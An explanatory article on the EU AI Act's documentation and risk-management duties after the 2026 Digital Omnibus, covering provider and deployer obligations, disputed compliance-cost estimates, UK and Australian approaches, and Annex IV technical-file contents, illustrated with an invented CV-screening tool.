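# Documentation and Risk-Management Obligations for AI Systems

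## The obligations and how they fit together

Documentation and risk-management obligations are legal duties on organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These organisations must record how their systems work, look for ways the systems could harm people, reduce those risks, and keep the evidence for a regulator to examine. The main example is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on AI, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. In July 2026 the EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendments postponed the Act's main documentation duties and changed several definitions, so older descriptions of the Act are often wrong.

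### Why regulators ask for documents

A developer knows what data went into an AI system, which tests were run and how the system did on them, but regulators and people the system has turned down start without this knowledge. The European Commission, in its overview *AI Act*, says rules are needed partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a particular decision, which makes it hard to judge whether, say, a job applicant was unfairly disadvantaged. A duty to document requires the developer to record some of this knowledge where outsiders can read it.

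Harm from AI is also hard to foresee. The Digital Omnibus lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as risks specific to AI systems. Some of these appear only with particular groups of people, or in settings that the developer never tried. No legislator could write a list of forbidden defects that covered exam marking, border control and surgery. The Act therefore prescribes a process in which the developer must search for the risks in its own system and record what it found and what it did about them. A weakness of this process is that the developer has an interest in finding no risks.

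Developers have to create the records before anyone complains. By the time an authority opens an investigation, the engineers may have left and the developer may have retrained the model, and nobody can then run the tests that should have been run before the sale. Article 18 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, requires the developer to keep the main documents for ten years after the system goes on the market. An authority can make a reasoned request for the developer to demonstrate that the system complies, and the developer must do so without the authority first proving a defect. Bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain the same documents through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks AI systems on the market.

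The EU took most of this system from product-safety law. Makers of lifts, toys and medical devices have long had to compile a technical file, check the product against the legal requirements (a conformity assessment), sign a declaration and attach the CE marking. National authorities then police the market. For some products, an officially designated independent organisation, called a notified body, takes part in the check. These terms reappear in the AI Act's definitions, which are on the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

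Data protection law supplied the model for the impact assessment, a written study of how a system may affect people in a particular setting. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry one out before it processes personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk, and the AI Act lets organisations reuse parts of that work. Product-safety law places its duties mainly on the maker, and data protection law mainly on the organisation that decides to use the data. The AI Act has duties of both kinds. It also extends the product-safety model beyond physical injury to cover fundamental rights. Engineers can measure the load at which a lift cable fails, but they have no comparable figure for how much inequality is acceptable in a ranking of job applicants.

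### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

An invented example helps to distinguish the terms. A small software firm sells a CV-screening tool to a city council that receives 10,000 job applications a year. The tool scores each applicant by comparing their CV with the job description. The council's recruiters look at the scores when choosing whom to interview, but are free to disregard them.

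The firm is the provider because it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, even if it does so for free. The council is the deployer because it is an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority. A person who uses a system for private, non-professional purposes is not a deployer.

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but gives no formula for combining the two. Suppose the tool misreads CVs with an unusual layout and scores one applicant in a hundred too low. About 100 people a year then lose a fair chance of an interview. Another fault, which marks down applicants for career gaps caused by a disability, might affect only 20. The council could still reasonably rank the second fault as the greater risk, because it amounts to discrimination and would affect the same people each time they applied.

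The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the two ways a system can be classified as high-risk.

The product route covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The Digital Omnibus narrowed this route by excluding components that serve only convenience, efficiency or performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Machinery has moved almost entirely to its own regulation, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that regulation that apply by August 2028.

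The listed-use route depends on what the provider intends the system for. Annex III of the Act names eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Within each area, only the specific uses listed count as high-risk, though the Commission can amend the list. A high-risk label does not ban a system.

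A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which in data protection law means automatically using personal data to evaluate them, for instance to predict their performance at work. The provider itself decides whether a system is exempt. If it decides that one is, it must write down its reasons before the sale, register the system in an EU database and show the reasons to an authority on request.

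The CV tool is unlikely to qualify for an exemption. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a nearly identical product, a ranking tool that recruiters may override, and class it as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. In the Commission's reading, human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so requiring a recruiter to sign off each ranking would not exempt the tool. Splitting it into harmless-looking modules would not help either, because the Commission would assess the combination as one system. A program that only converted CVs to a common file format could qualify for the exemption. The Commission published this draft in May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline for the guidelines, and took comments until 23 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only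 the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A deployer can also become a provider. Under Article 25, reproduced as amended in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, an organisation becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Suppose the council drops the firm's tool and sets up a general office chatbot to rank applicants instead. If the chatbot's sales material presented it as suitable for any task, the European Commission would treat hiring as one of its intended purposes, and the seller would be the provider of a high-risk system. If the material consistently excluded such uses, the council would probably become the provider. It might then have to document a system it did not build, because a seller that has clearly ruled out conversion to high-risk use does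 not have to give the new provider documentation or technical access.

### The chain of duties

The duties follow a system from its design to its inspection, and most of them leave a record on which somebody further along relies.

| Step | Who carries it out | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Provider | Written reasons, if the provider claims an exemption |
| Risk management | Provider | Risks found, measures taken, risk that remains |
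| Technical documentation | Provider | A file showing how the system meets the requirements |
| Quality management system | Provider | Written policies and procedures |
| Conformity assessment | Provider, with a notified body for some systems | Declaration of conformity, CE marking |
| Use | Deployer | Logs, notices to people affected, an impact assessment in some cases |
| Monitoring | Provider and deployer | Performance data, incident reports |
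| Inspection | Market surveillance authority or AI Office | Findings, orders to correct, fines |

The obligations start from the tool's intended purpose, which the firm defines in its instructions, sales material and technical file. That purpose determines the tool's classification and the scope of the risk work. The firm has to identify the known and foreseeable risks of the tool in its intended use, then estimate them for both that use and foreseeable misuse, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of High-risk AI systems* (2024). For a CV tool, foreseeable misuse would surely include a recruiter rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their CVs. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* describes the process as continuous, so it does not end at the sale.

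The results go into the technical documentation, which must allow an authority or a notified body to judge whether the AI system complies. The quality management system covers the organisation, and its written procedures are meant to ensure that the firm works as carefully on the next version. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for the technical documentation, and they may scale the quality management system to their size as long as the level of protection stays the same.

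The firm then carries out the conformity assessment itself, since among the listed uses only biometric systems currently involve a notified body. It checks the tool against the requirements, signs the declaration, attaches the CE marking and registers the tool in the EU database. The Act provides for no outside examination before the council starts to use the tool. An inspector may be the first independent expert to read the file, so the quality of the whole process depends heavily on the firm's honesty and on how likely an inspection is.

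The council has its own duties from the first day of use. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must follow the firm's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it uses the tool. As a public authority, it must also check that the tool is in the EU database and not use it if it is missing, and before first use it must assess the effects on fundamental rights and send the results to the market surveillance authority. These duties fall on the council, although *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP by a contributor who helps deployers prepare, reports that many deployers regard compliance as "the vendor's job".

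Both organisations monitor the tool. The firm collects experience from its customers to find faults that need correction, while the council watches how the tool performs on its own applicants. If the council has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must inform the firm and the authority without undue delay and stop using the tool. A change to the system requires a new conformity assessment if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

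National market surveillance authorities usually carry out inspections. However, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, inspects most systems built on a general-purpose model that the system's provider, or another company in the same group, developed. Such a model can perform many tasks and go into many products, and its provider has separate documentation duties under the Act.

### The timetable and the 2026 delay

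The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but their providers could not be fined until a year later. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Because the postponement also covers the classification rules, the chain in the table does not yet bind anybody in practice. A job applicant rejected by a CV tool today has to rely on data protection and discrimination law.

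Two delays explain the change. First, the harmonised standards were not ready. These are technical specifications, and companies that follow them are presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The bodies published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Second, member states were late in setting up the national authorities and conformity-assessment arrangements that the Act needs. The Digital Omnibus concludes that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without justification.

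The Commission had wanted to tie the new dates to the availability of standards. Under its November 2025 proposal, the duties would have started within six or twelve months of a Commission decision confirming that standards and other compliance tools were available (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, rejected this and chose fixed dates. Companies now know when they must be ready, but the dates will hold even if the standards are late again.

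A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to sell early and then leave the design unchanged, although software that changes often may not stay exempt for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. If the firm first sold its system to the council in November 2027, it would therefore have until that date to comply, provided it did not significantly change the design. The example assumes a first sale in 2028, so both the firm and the council must meet every duty from the outset.

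## What government and consultancy reports proposed and what they said it would cost

Before proposing the AI Act in April 2021, the European Commission paid CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to estimate what such duties would cost. Most later figures, including those that opponents of the Act quote, are reworked from that study's estimates. Nobody can yet check these figures against actual costs, because the duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

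### The 2021 study

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, used the Standard Cost Model, which almost all EU governments have adopted to estimate what regulation costs. The analyst breaks a legal duty into activities such as checking data, holding meetings and filling in forms, then multiplies the time each activity takes by an hourly wage. The times come from a standard table and assume a normally efficient business. The team used the German government's table and a wage of €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector. It then presented the results to companies at one workshop and to accreditation and standards bodies at another, and followed up with interviews.

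The team had no draft law to work from, so it estimated the cost of meeting the five requirements in the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI for a system that costs €170,000 to develop. That figure is the midpoint of the $100,000 to $300,000 range the team found in price guides on commercial websites. A system that cost twice as much to develop would count as two units and incur twice the compliance cost.

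| Requirement | Hours of work | Cost of those hours (€) | Extra staff and purchases (€) | Total (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86.3 | 2,763 | none | 2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37.2 | 1,190 | 3,200 | 4,390 |
| Information for users | 113.3 | 3,627 | none | 3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27.0 | 864 | 6,900 | 7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79.2 | 2,533 | 8,200 | 10,733 |
| All five | 343.0 | 10,977 | 18,300 | 29,277 |

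The total is 17.2% of the development cost. The hours come to about nine weeks of one person's work, and most of the rest pays for a fifth of a full-time post. Documents and information for users, the paperwork that critics of regulation tend to complain about, make up just over a quarter of the total, while testing and oversight cost more than twice as much.

Careful developers would do some of this work without a law, so Renda and colleagues deducted 36% from the cost, leaving €18,629, or 11% of the development cost. They based the deduction on assumptions, not on observations of what firms already do. They ranked industries by how heavily they use data, assumed that IT, the most data-intensive, would already be doing half of the required work, and placed the other industries below it in proportion. They also assumed that the other industries would largely catch up by 2025.

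The wage is another weak point, since most experts at one workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. The team kept it because those experts worked in richer countries and the estimate was for the whole EU. If both the hourly wage and the cost of the extra posts doubled, the total would rise to about €53,000, or 31% of €170,000. The true share would be lower, since higher wages would also make the system more expensive to develop.

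Renda and colleagues call the €29,277 an annual cost, but to project it to the whole economy they multiply it by each year's new investment in AI, so they count it only once per system. This matters for a system used for five years, because a firm prepares its training data mainly at the start but must pay the part-time data officer and the person overseeing the system every year.

The largest omission is fees for outside lawyers and consultants. Renda and colleagues left these out because they depend on a company's size, expertise and preferences, and because AI compliance work had no market price yet. Companies told the team that they would need advice on all the requirements, especially those on training data, record-keeping and information for users. The team found that lawyers charged between €250 and €1,600 an hour, and consultancies from the low thousands to hundreds of thousands of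 euros per project. Thirty hours of legal advice at those rates would cost between €7,500 and €48,000, so the fees alone could exceed everything in the table.

The estimates also leave out the income a company loses while it waits for a certificate, and most of the one-off cost of adapting to a new law. The budget for security testing looks low. The team listed a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into the system, at €5,000 to €10,000 and an external attack team at about €5,000, but the total includes only one €5,000 charge. After the study appeared, legislators added duties, including the deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment, which these figures don't cover.

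### One product or five

A provider also needs a quality management system. The study based its cost estimate on a single expert, Koen Cobbaert of the health technology company Philips, who described what a company with 100 employees would pay to bring one medical device to market. Six of the eleven people who answered a survey at the workshop called his figures the most realistic.

Cobbaert puts the initial cost of a new system at €193,000 to €330,000 and the annual cost after that at €71,400, most of it the salary of one person to maintain the system. The initial cost includes €13,000 to €37,500 for documenting and reviewing the individual product. A company pays that part again for each product, so dividing the total by the number of products would understate the cost per product. The table below separates this per-product cost from the rest and assumes, as Cobbaert's figures imply, that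 the annual cost stays the same with five products.

| First-year cost per product (€) | Company with one product | Company with five products |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up and auditing the quality system | 180,000–292,550 | 36,000–58,510 |
| Documenting and reviewing the product | 13,000–37,500 | 13,000–37,500 |
| Running the quality system | 71,400 | 14,280 |
| Total | 264,400–401,450 | 63,280–110,290 |

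With one product, the company pays more for the quality system in its first year than it paid to develop the AI. The cost per product falls by about three quarters if the company has five products. Adding these sums to the €29,277 would count some work twice, because both include some testing and documentation.

The figures are too high for many providers because they are based on the rules for medical devices, under which a notified body audits the company and reviews the product. The firm that sells the CV-screening tool would need neither check, so its initial cost would fall to between about €125,000 and €225,000, and its annual cost to €62,400. It might also not need the separate information security system, for which the study includes €30,000 on the expectation that such systems would become good practice.

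Small companies would pay more per employee. Renda and colleagues assumed that half of most set-up costs, and all of the annual cost, stay the same whatever the size of the company. On their formula, a company with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, and a company with ten would pay €177,000 to €252,000. For the company with ten, that is at least €17,700 per employee, compared with €2,600 to €4,000 in a company with 100. Nobody has published a measured saving from the lighter quality systems that the EU now allows small companies to use.

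A company that already has a quality system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it and bring one product to market. Renda and colleagues also add the full €71,400 a year for such a company, although they write that its cost of upkeep is indistinguishable from normal business. If they are right, an established manufacturer's annual cost is closer to €9,000, the price of the yearly audit.

### The Commission's lower figure

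The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposed Act, used the study but arrived at a much lower estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 per system. It first removed the €10,733 for robustness and accuracy, on the grounds that any competent developer makes sure its product works. It then assigned the cost of human oversight, €5,000 to €8,000 a year, to the organisation using the system. That left about €10,000 for the provider, from which it deducted a third for work that firms would do anyway.

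The officials describe this as roughly 4–5% of €170,000, although the arithmetic gives 3.5–4.1%. They applied the higher percentage to a forecast of €65 billion in European AI investment in 2025, and assumed that 5–15% of systems would be high-risk. The result was €100 million to €500 million for the whole EU that year, plus around €100 million for outside assessments.

Some of the reduction is reasonable, because a hospital would not buy a diagnostic tool that nobody had tested for accuracy. But the Act requires evidence of robustness in a form that an inspector can use, so a developer that tests informally would still have to do more. Moving the cost of oversight to the deployer does not remove it either. The council in the CV example would pay it every year out of public money.

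The officials also left out the cost of setting up a quality system, reasoning that companies whose products need outside assessment already have one. This is plausible for makers of medical devices but less so for small software companies, which Renda and colleagues say are the most likely to lack one. The Act also requires providers that assess themselves to have a quality system.

### The €31 billion estimate

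In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation published a far larger estimate. The Center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller added in the Center's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, that a typical small or medium-sized company deploying a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000.

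CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the study team's reply, says Mueller appears to have multiplied the study's 17% by its highest forecast of all AI investment. The study's tables support this, since the upper estimates for 2021 to 2025, which cover every AI system in the EU and deduct nothing for existing practice, add up to €31.3 billion.

Most AI systems do not carry these duties. Renda and colleagues assumed that 10% would be high-risk. On that assumption, and after the deduction for existing practice, the same tables give €1.0 billion to €2.4 billion over the same five years. Counting only high-risk systems accounts for nearly all of the gap, since it cuts the total by 90%, while the deduction takes off less than a quarter. If every high-risk system needed outside assessment, the upper figure would rise to about €4.4 billion, but most do not need it.

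Mueller defended his estimate in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). He said that it included quality systems, which the Commission had ignored, and that the debate depended on what fraction of systems would count as high-risk. Commission staff replied that including quality systems would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already had them. Mueller had a point about the omission, but it does not support the €31 billion figure, which the study's tables produce without including any quality system. He was also right that the fraction matters most. Neither the 10% nor the Commission's 5–15% came from a count of systems, and each extra ten percentage points would add up to €2.4 billion over the five years.

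Mueller also measured the Act's reach by sector and put about 35% of the economy in high-risk sectors, including education, finance and health. CEPS replied that the Act covers particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for example, the proposal covered systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, but would not cover a timetabling program.

The study team had a weaker case against the €400,000 figure. They complained that Mueller had probably just added the upper initial cost of a quality system to the annual cost, but their own study does the same and gives €401,450 as the top of the range for a company with 100 employees and no existing system. Mueller's error was to present this as a cost for companies that deploy high-risk AI, when it falls on providers. Carvill's *AI investing set to take a hammer blow?* also reports his claim that a business with a turnover of €10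 million would lose 40% of its profit. The claim fits a company that makes €1 million in profit and pays the full €400,000 in one year, but not later years or a company with several products.

*The AI Act*, a 2022 report by Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues at the Italian consultancy Intellera, reviewed the Commission's calculation and reworked it for small and medium-sized firms. One scenario applied the standard cost model directly to these firms, and another replaced the value of the AI market with spending on research and development. This replacement affects the estimate because the 2021 study calculated the number of AI systems by dividing the market's value by €170,000, and forecasts of that value varied widely. The two forecasts that Renda and colleagues used for EU investment in 2025 were €32 billion and €66 billion.

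### New figures from the 2025 omnibus

In the explanatory memorandum to its November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Commission estimated that the amendments would save businesses, authorities and the public between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) projected that the wider package of digital reforms would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, so the changes to the AI Act accounted for a small part of the projected savings.

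In 2021, the Commission expected the high-risk requirements to cost €100 million to €500 million in a year. The saving is about as large, even though the proposal left most of those requirements in place. The memorandum does not state what period the saving covers, so it may be several years, and the figure includes savings by public authorities. The Commission did not carry out a new impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. It relied on its own analysis, consultations and, in many cases, the original 2021 assessment.

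The projected savings also do not reflect the law that the EU adopted. The Commission had proposed ending the registration requirement for providers who consider their systems exempt from the high-risk rules, but the final regulation kept it. The memorandum did identify uncertainty as a cost that the 2021 study had not priced. It warned that delays in issuing standards and establishing national authorities could significantly increase what companies spend on compliance, since a company that prepares without a standard may have to redo the work.

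Industry groups have revived the older estimates. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), head of the digital industry trade association DIGITALEUROPE, put the initial cost for a company with 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000, with up to €150,000 a year afterwards. She cites the 2021 study for the lower figure, which is the top of that study's range for a company of that size and already includes the first year's upkeep. For the higher figure, she cites a German AI Association study that lists €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. Those items add up to €600,000, but the largest is a yearly cost rather than an initial one.

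She also gives DIGITALEUROPE's estimate that complying with the Act costs €3.3 billion a year. The 2021 study's upper estimates for high-risk systems in 2025 were the same €3.3 billion worldwide and €726 million in the EU. Whatever its origin, the newer figure could not have been a measurement of high-risk compliance, because those duties were not yet in force.

Her account of a manufacturer is more informative. Animals kept setting off the company's safety light barriers at night and stopping production. The company developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, but dropped the project after reviewing the documentation, bias evidence, penetration tests and monitoring that the AI Act would require. No cost model captures this kind of loss. But regulators should be concerned about failures in a camera that detects whether someone is standing near a dangerous machine. The EU removed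 most machinery from the Act four months after her article.

The German AI Association (KIBV, 2026) collected similar accounts in its response to the omnibus proposal. One mid-sized industrial AI company said it had invested "enormous resources in personnel and external consultancy" without adding real value to its product. A small legal technology company counted about a thousand pages of relevant rules, more than it could study. KIBV calls these cases representative but does not show how it chose them. Still, the cases suggest that the 2021 study left out an expense that companies incur, and that companies began to incur it well before the main duties applied.

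### Britain's white paper and Australia's guardrails

Other governments asked less of companies. In March 2023 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It drew on responses to a 2022 policy paper and on a review by the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance. The white paper proposed five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and the ability to contest decisions and obtain redress.

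The white paper created no new legal duties for developers. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines, financial services and data protection, were to apply the principles in their own fields, at first without a statutory duty to do so. The department recommended that companies use impact assessments, audits and technical standards to show that they followed the principles. A British council buying the CV tool could ask the firm for a technical file, but the white paper would not require the firm to have one. This approach kept the direct cost of new AI rules close to zero and left applicants to rely on equality and data protection law.

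The government confirmed the approach in February 2024 and asked the main regulators to publish their plans by the end of April. Labour won the election that July and promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, but Britain still has no general AI statute. Those developers are a much narrower group than the providers of high-risk systems in the EU.

Australia's proposal was closer to the European model. In September 2024 its Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The department had received more than 500 submissions to an earlier consultation and was advised by a temporary group of AI experts. The paper proposed ten guardrails for developers and deployers, including a risk-management process, controls on data, testing before and after release, human oversight, and a way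 for people to challenge decisions. Organisations would also have to undergo a conformity assessment and keep records that let outsiders check compliance.

The department leaned towards defining high risk through general principles, such as the severity of possible harm to people's rights, health or legal position, whereas the EU uses a list. Principles can cover harmful uses that a list would miss, but they make it harder for a company to know in advance whether it must pay for compliance. The European dispute shows how much a cost estimate can depend on that question. The paper offered three legal routes: amending existing laws one by one, passing a framework law to guide those amendments, or adopting a single AI act for the whole economy.

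In August 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing work on mandatory AI guardrails until reviews of existing law had shown where the gaps were. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the separate guardrails and relied on existing laws, voluntary guidance and a new AI Safety Institute. Australian companies can still follow much of the proposed process, but no regulator can fine them for leaving out a guardrail.

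### What the large consultancies recommend

The big consultancies advise their clients to set up much the same processes whether or not a law requires them. The usual programme starts with an inventory of every AI system in the organisation. Staff then sort the systems into risk tiers, document the riskier ones more fully, and report to a committee that can stop a project. The AI Act does not require deployers to keep a general list of the AI they use, but it is hard to see how a large organisation could find its high-risk systems without one.

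The evidence behind this advice consists largely of surveys. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a KPMG-funded study led by researchers at the University of Melbourne, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 70% thought AI regulation was necessary, and two thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. The researchers recommended stronger governance and more training. The survey is good evidence that careless use is common, which supports a duty of human oversight, but it did not test whether governance programmes reduce it.

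McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* is based on a survey of nearly 2,000 people in 105 countries. About half of those whose organisations used AI said it had caused at least one negative consequence, most often through inaccuracy. The companies that reported the greatest benefits from AI were more likely to have rules on when a person must check a model's output, and McKinsey presents such rules as one of several practices that distinguish successful companies. But these companies may also have more money and better managers, which would make them better both at using AI and at writing rules for it.

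EY made the strongest commercial claim in its *Responsible AI Pulse survey* of October 2025, which covered 975 senior executives at companies with annual revenues above $1 billion. Almost all reported financial losses from AI-related risks, and 64% put the losses above $1 million. Executives whose companies had real-time monitoring and an oversight committee were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth. EY recommended written principles, controls, and training for senior managers.

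All three firms sell the kind of help their reports recommend, and the gaps in their research tend to make buying it look more worthwhile. The executives in EY's survey estimated their own losses, and many had probably helped set up the committees whose effects they were judging. A company with revenues in the billions can also spread the cost of a committee over many systems, which the CV firm cannot. None of these surveys made the comparison that would be useful to a small provider, between similar companies that did and did not adopt such a programme, with the consultant's fee included in the cost.

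## What the technical file must contain

Under Article 11 of the AI Act, a provider must write the technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service, and must then keep it up to date. The file must set out the evidence of compliance "in a clear and comprehensive form", according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page. The maker of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, writes a single file for both the product rules and the AI Act. The list of required contents is long, although much of it draws on data work and testing that the 2021 cost study priced separately. That study priced documents and records before the AI Act was drafted.

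### The nine parts of Annex IV

Annex IV sets the minimum contents "as applicable to the relevant AI system", so a software company can leave out the photographs that a machine builder must include. The left and middle columns below summarize the European Commission's *Annex IV* page.

| Part | What the provider writes | What a regulator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, version, hardware, user interface, links to other software, instructions for use | Whether the system in use is the one the provider assessed |
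| 2. Elements and development | Design choices, outside models and tools, data, tests, oversight measures, cybersecurity | What the developers optimised for and what they gave up to get it |
| 3. Functioning and control | Accuracy overall and for particular groups, limits, foreseeable side effects | Which people bear most of the errors |
| 4. Performance metrics | Why the chosen measures suit this system | Whether a flattering measure hides a fault |
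| 5. Risk management | A detailed description of the risk-management system | Which risks the provider looked for and which it missed |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes over the system's life | Whether a change called for a new conformity assessment |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or the provider's own solutions | How much the regulator has to judge for itself |
| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | Who takes legal responsibility |
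| 9. Monitoring after sale | How the provider evaluates the system in use, with its monitoring plan | Whether the provider would notice a fault |

Part 2 is by far the longest. The provider must explain the system's general logic, the reasons for its main design choices and what it was designed to optimise. For the CV-screening tool, the firm could optimise for agreement with recruiters' past choices or for how well people later did the job. These goals would produce different tools from the same CVs, so an inspector who knows which goal the firm chose also knows where to look for bias. The responsible staff must date and sign the test reports, so the inspector can tell whether the firm ran a test before the sale or after the first complaint.

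Part 7 will give many providers more work than the legislators expected. A provider that follows harmonised standards can mostly just list them, but the standards bodies have published only the one on quality management. A provider writing its file today therefore has to describe its own solutions in detail, and each authority will have to decide whether those solutions are good enough.

### Data and what they are supposed to measure

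The training, validation and testing data for a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The system learns from the training data, developers use the validation data to adjust it, and they hold back the testing data for an independent check. The European Commission's *Article 10* page lists what the provider has to manage: where the data came from, why any personal data were originally collected, how staff labelled and cleaned the data, what is missing and what biases the data may contain. Annex IV requires "datasheets" that describe these points. For a system developed without training on data, only the testing data have to meet the requirements.

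Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. The CV firm has records of whom employers interviewed but not of which applicants would have done the job well, so it assumes that the people interviewed were suitable. If the employers tended to pass over people with career gaps, the tool will learn to do so too, and it will look accurate whenever the firm tests it against similar decisions. The firm must pay particular attention to cases where the tool's outputs influence its later inputs, as would happen if the firm retrained it on the council's decisions after recruiters had begun to follow the scores.

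To test for bias against disabled applicants, the firm has to know who is disabled, but data protection law restricts the use of health data. The Digital Omnibus moved the exception for this purpose into a new Article 4a. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union allows a provider to use such data only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The provider must record its reasons, give no other party access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. An inspector who opens the file in its eighth year may therefore find bias test results that nobody can repeat.

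The June 2025 draft of the European data standard gave little help with this decision. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport, the working group's convenor, explained that the group had not standardised the exception because it was a permission rather than a requirement, and because the committee lacked the expertise. He asked how anyone would standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

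### A sample file for the CV tool

The extract below is invented and much shorter than a real file. It assumes that the firm first sells the tool in March 2028.

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Purpose (part 1) | Version 2.1. The tool scores CVs from 0 to 100 against a job description, to help council recruiters choose whom to interview. Recruiters must not reject an applicant on the score alone. |
| Training data (part 2) | 60,000 CVs that eight public employers received between 2021 and 2026, with each decision to interview or reject. The firm removed names, photographs and dates of birth. It assumes that the applicants whom employers interviewed were suitable. |
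| Test (part 2) | 2,000 CVs from two councils that supplied no training data. Two experienced recruiters, who did not see the scores, judged 500 of the applicants qualified. |
| Accuracy (part 3) | The tool gave 60 points or more to 440 of the 500 qualified applicants and to 225 of the other 1,500. |
| Known limits (part 3) | The tool often misreads scanned CVs and unusual layouts. It scores applicants with long career gaps too low. The firm has not tested it on applications for senior management posts. |

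The accuracy entry then gives results by group. An applicant counts as missed if the recruiters judged them qualified but the tool gave them fewer than 60 points.

| Group | Qualified applicants | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| Women | 240 | 30 | 12.5% |
| Men | 260 | 30 | 11.5% |
| Aged 50 or over | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Career gap of over a year | 80 | 20 | 25% |
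| Disclosed disability | 25 | 6 | 24% |

The tool sorted 1,715 of the 2,000 applicants correctly, or 86%, but a useless tool that gave everybody a low score would reach 75%. This is why part 4 requires the firm to defend its choice of measure. The share of qualified people missed is a better measure, because it counts those who unfairly lose the chance of an interview. An inspector should still ask how the 225 undeserved high scores divide between groups, since the council's interviews are limited and each undeserved place takes one from somebody else.

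The tool missed 25% of applicants with a career gap, compared with 9.5% of those without one, which should worry the firm. The figure for applicants with disabilities looks just as bad but is much less certain. The test included only 25 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 43%, and the firm needs more data to confirm or rule out discrimination.

### Model cards and datasheets

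Researchers had developed formats for much of this information before the Commission proposed the Act. Timnit Gebru and colleagues circulated *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018, taking the idea from the sheets that accompany electronic components. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed in 2019 with *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which proposed a short public document for each trained model.

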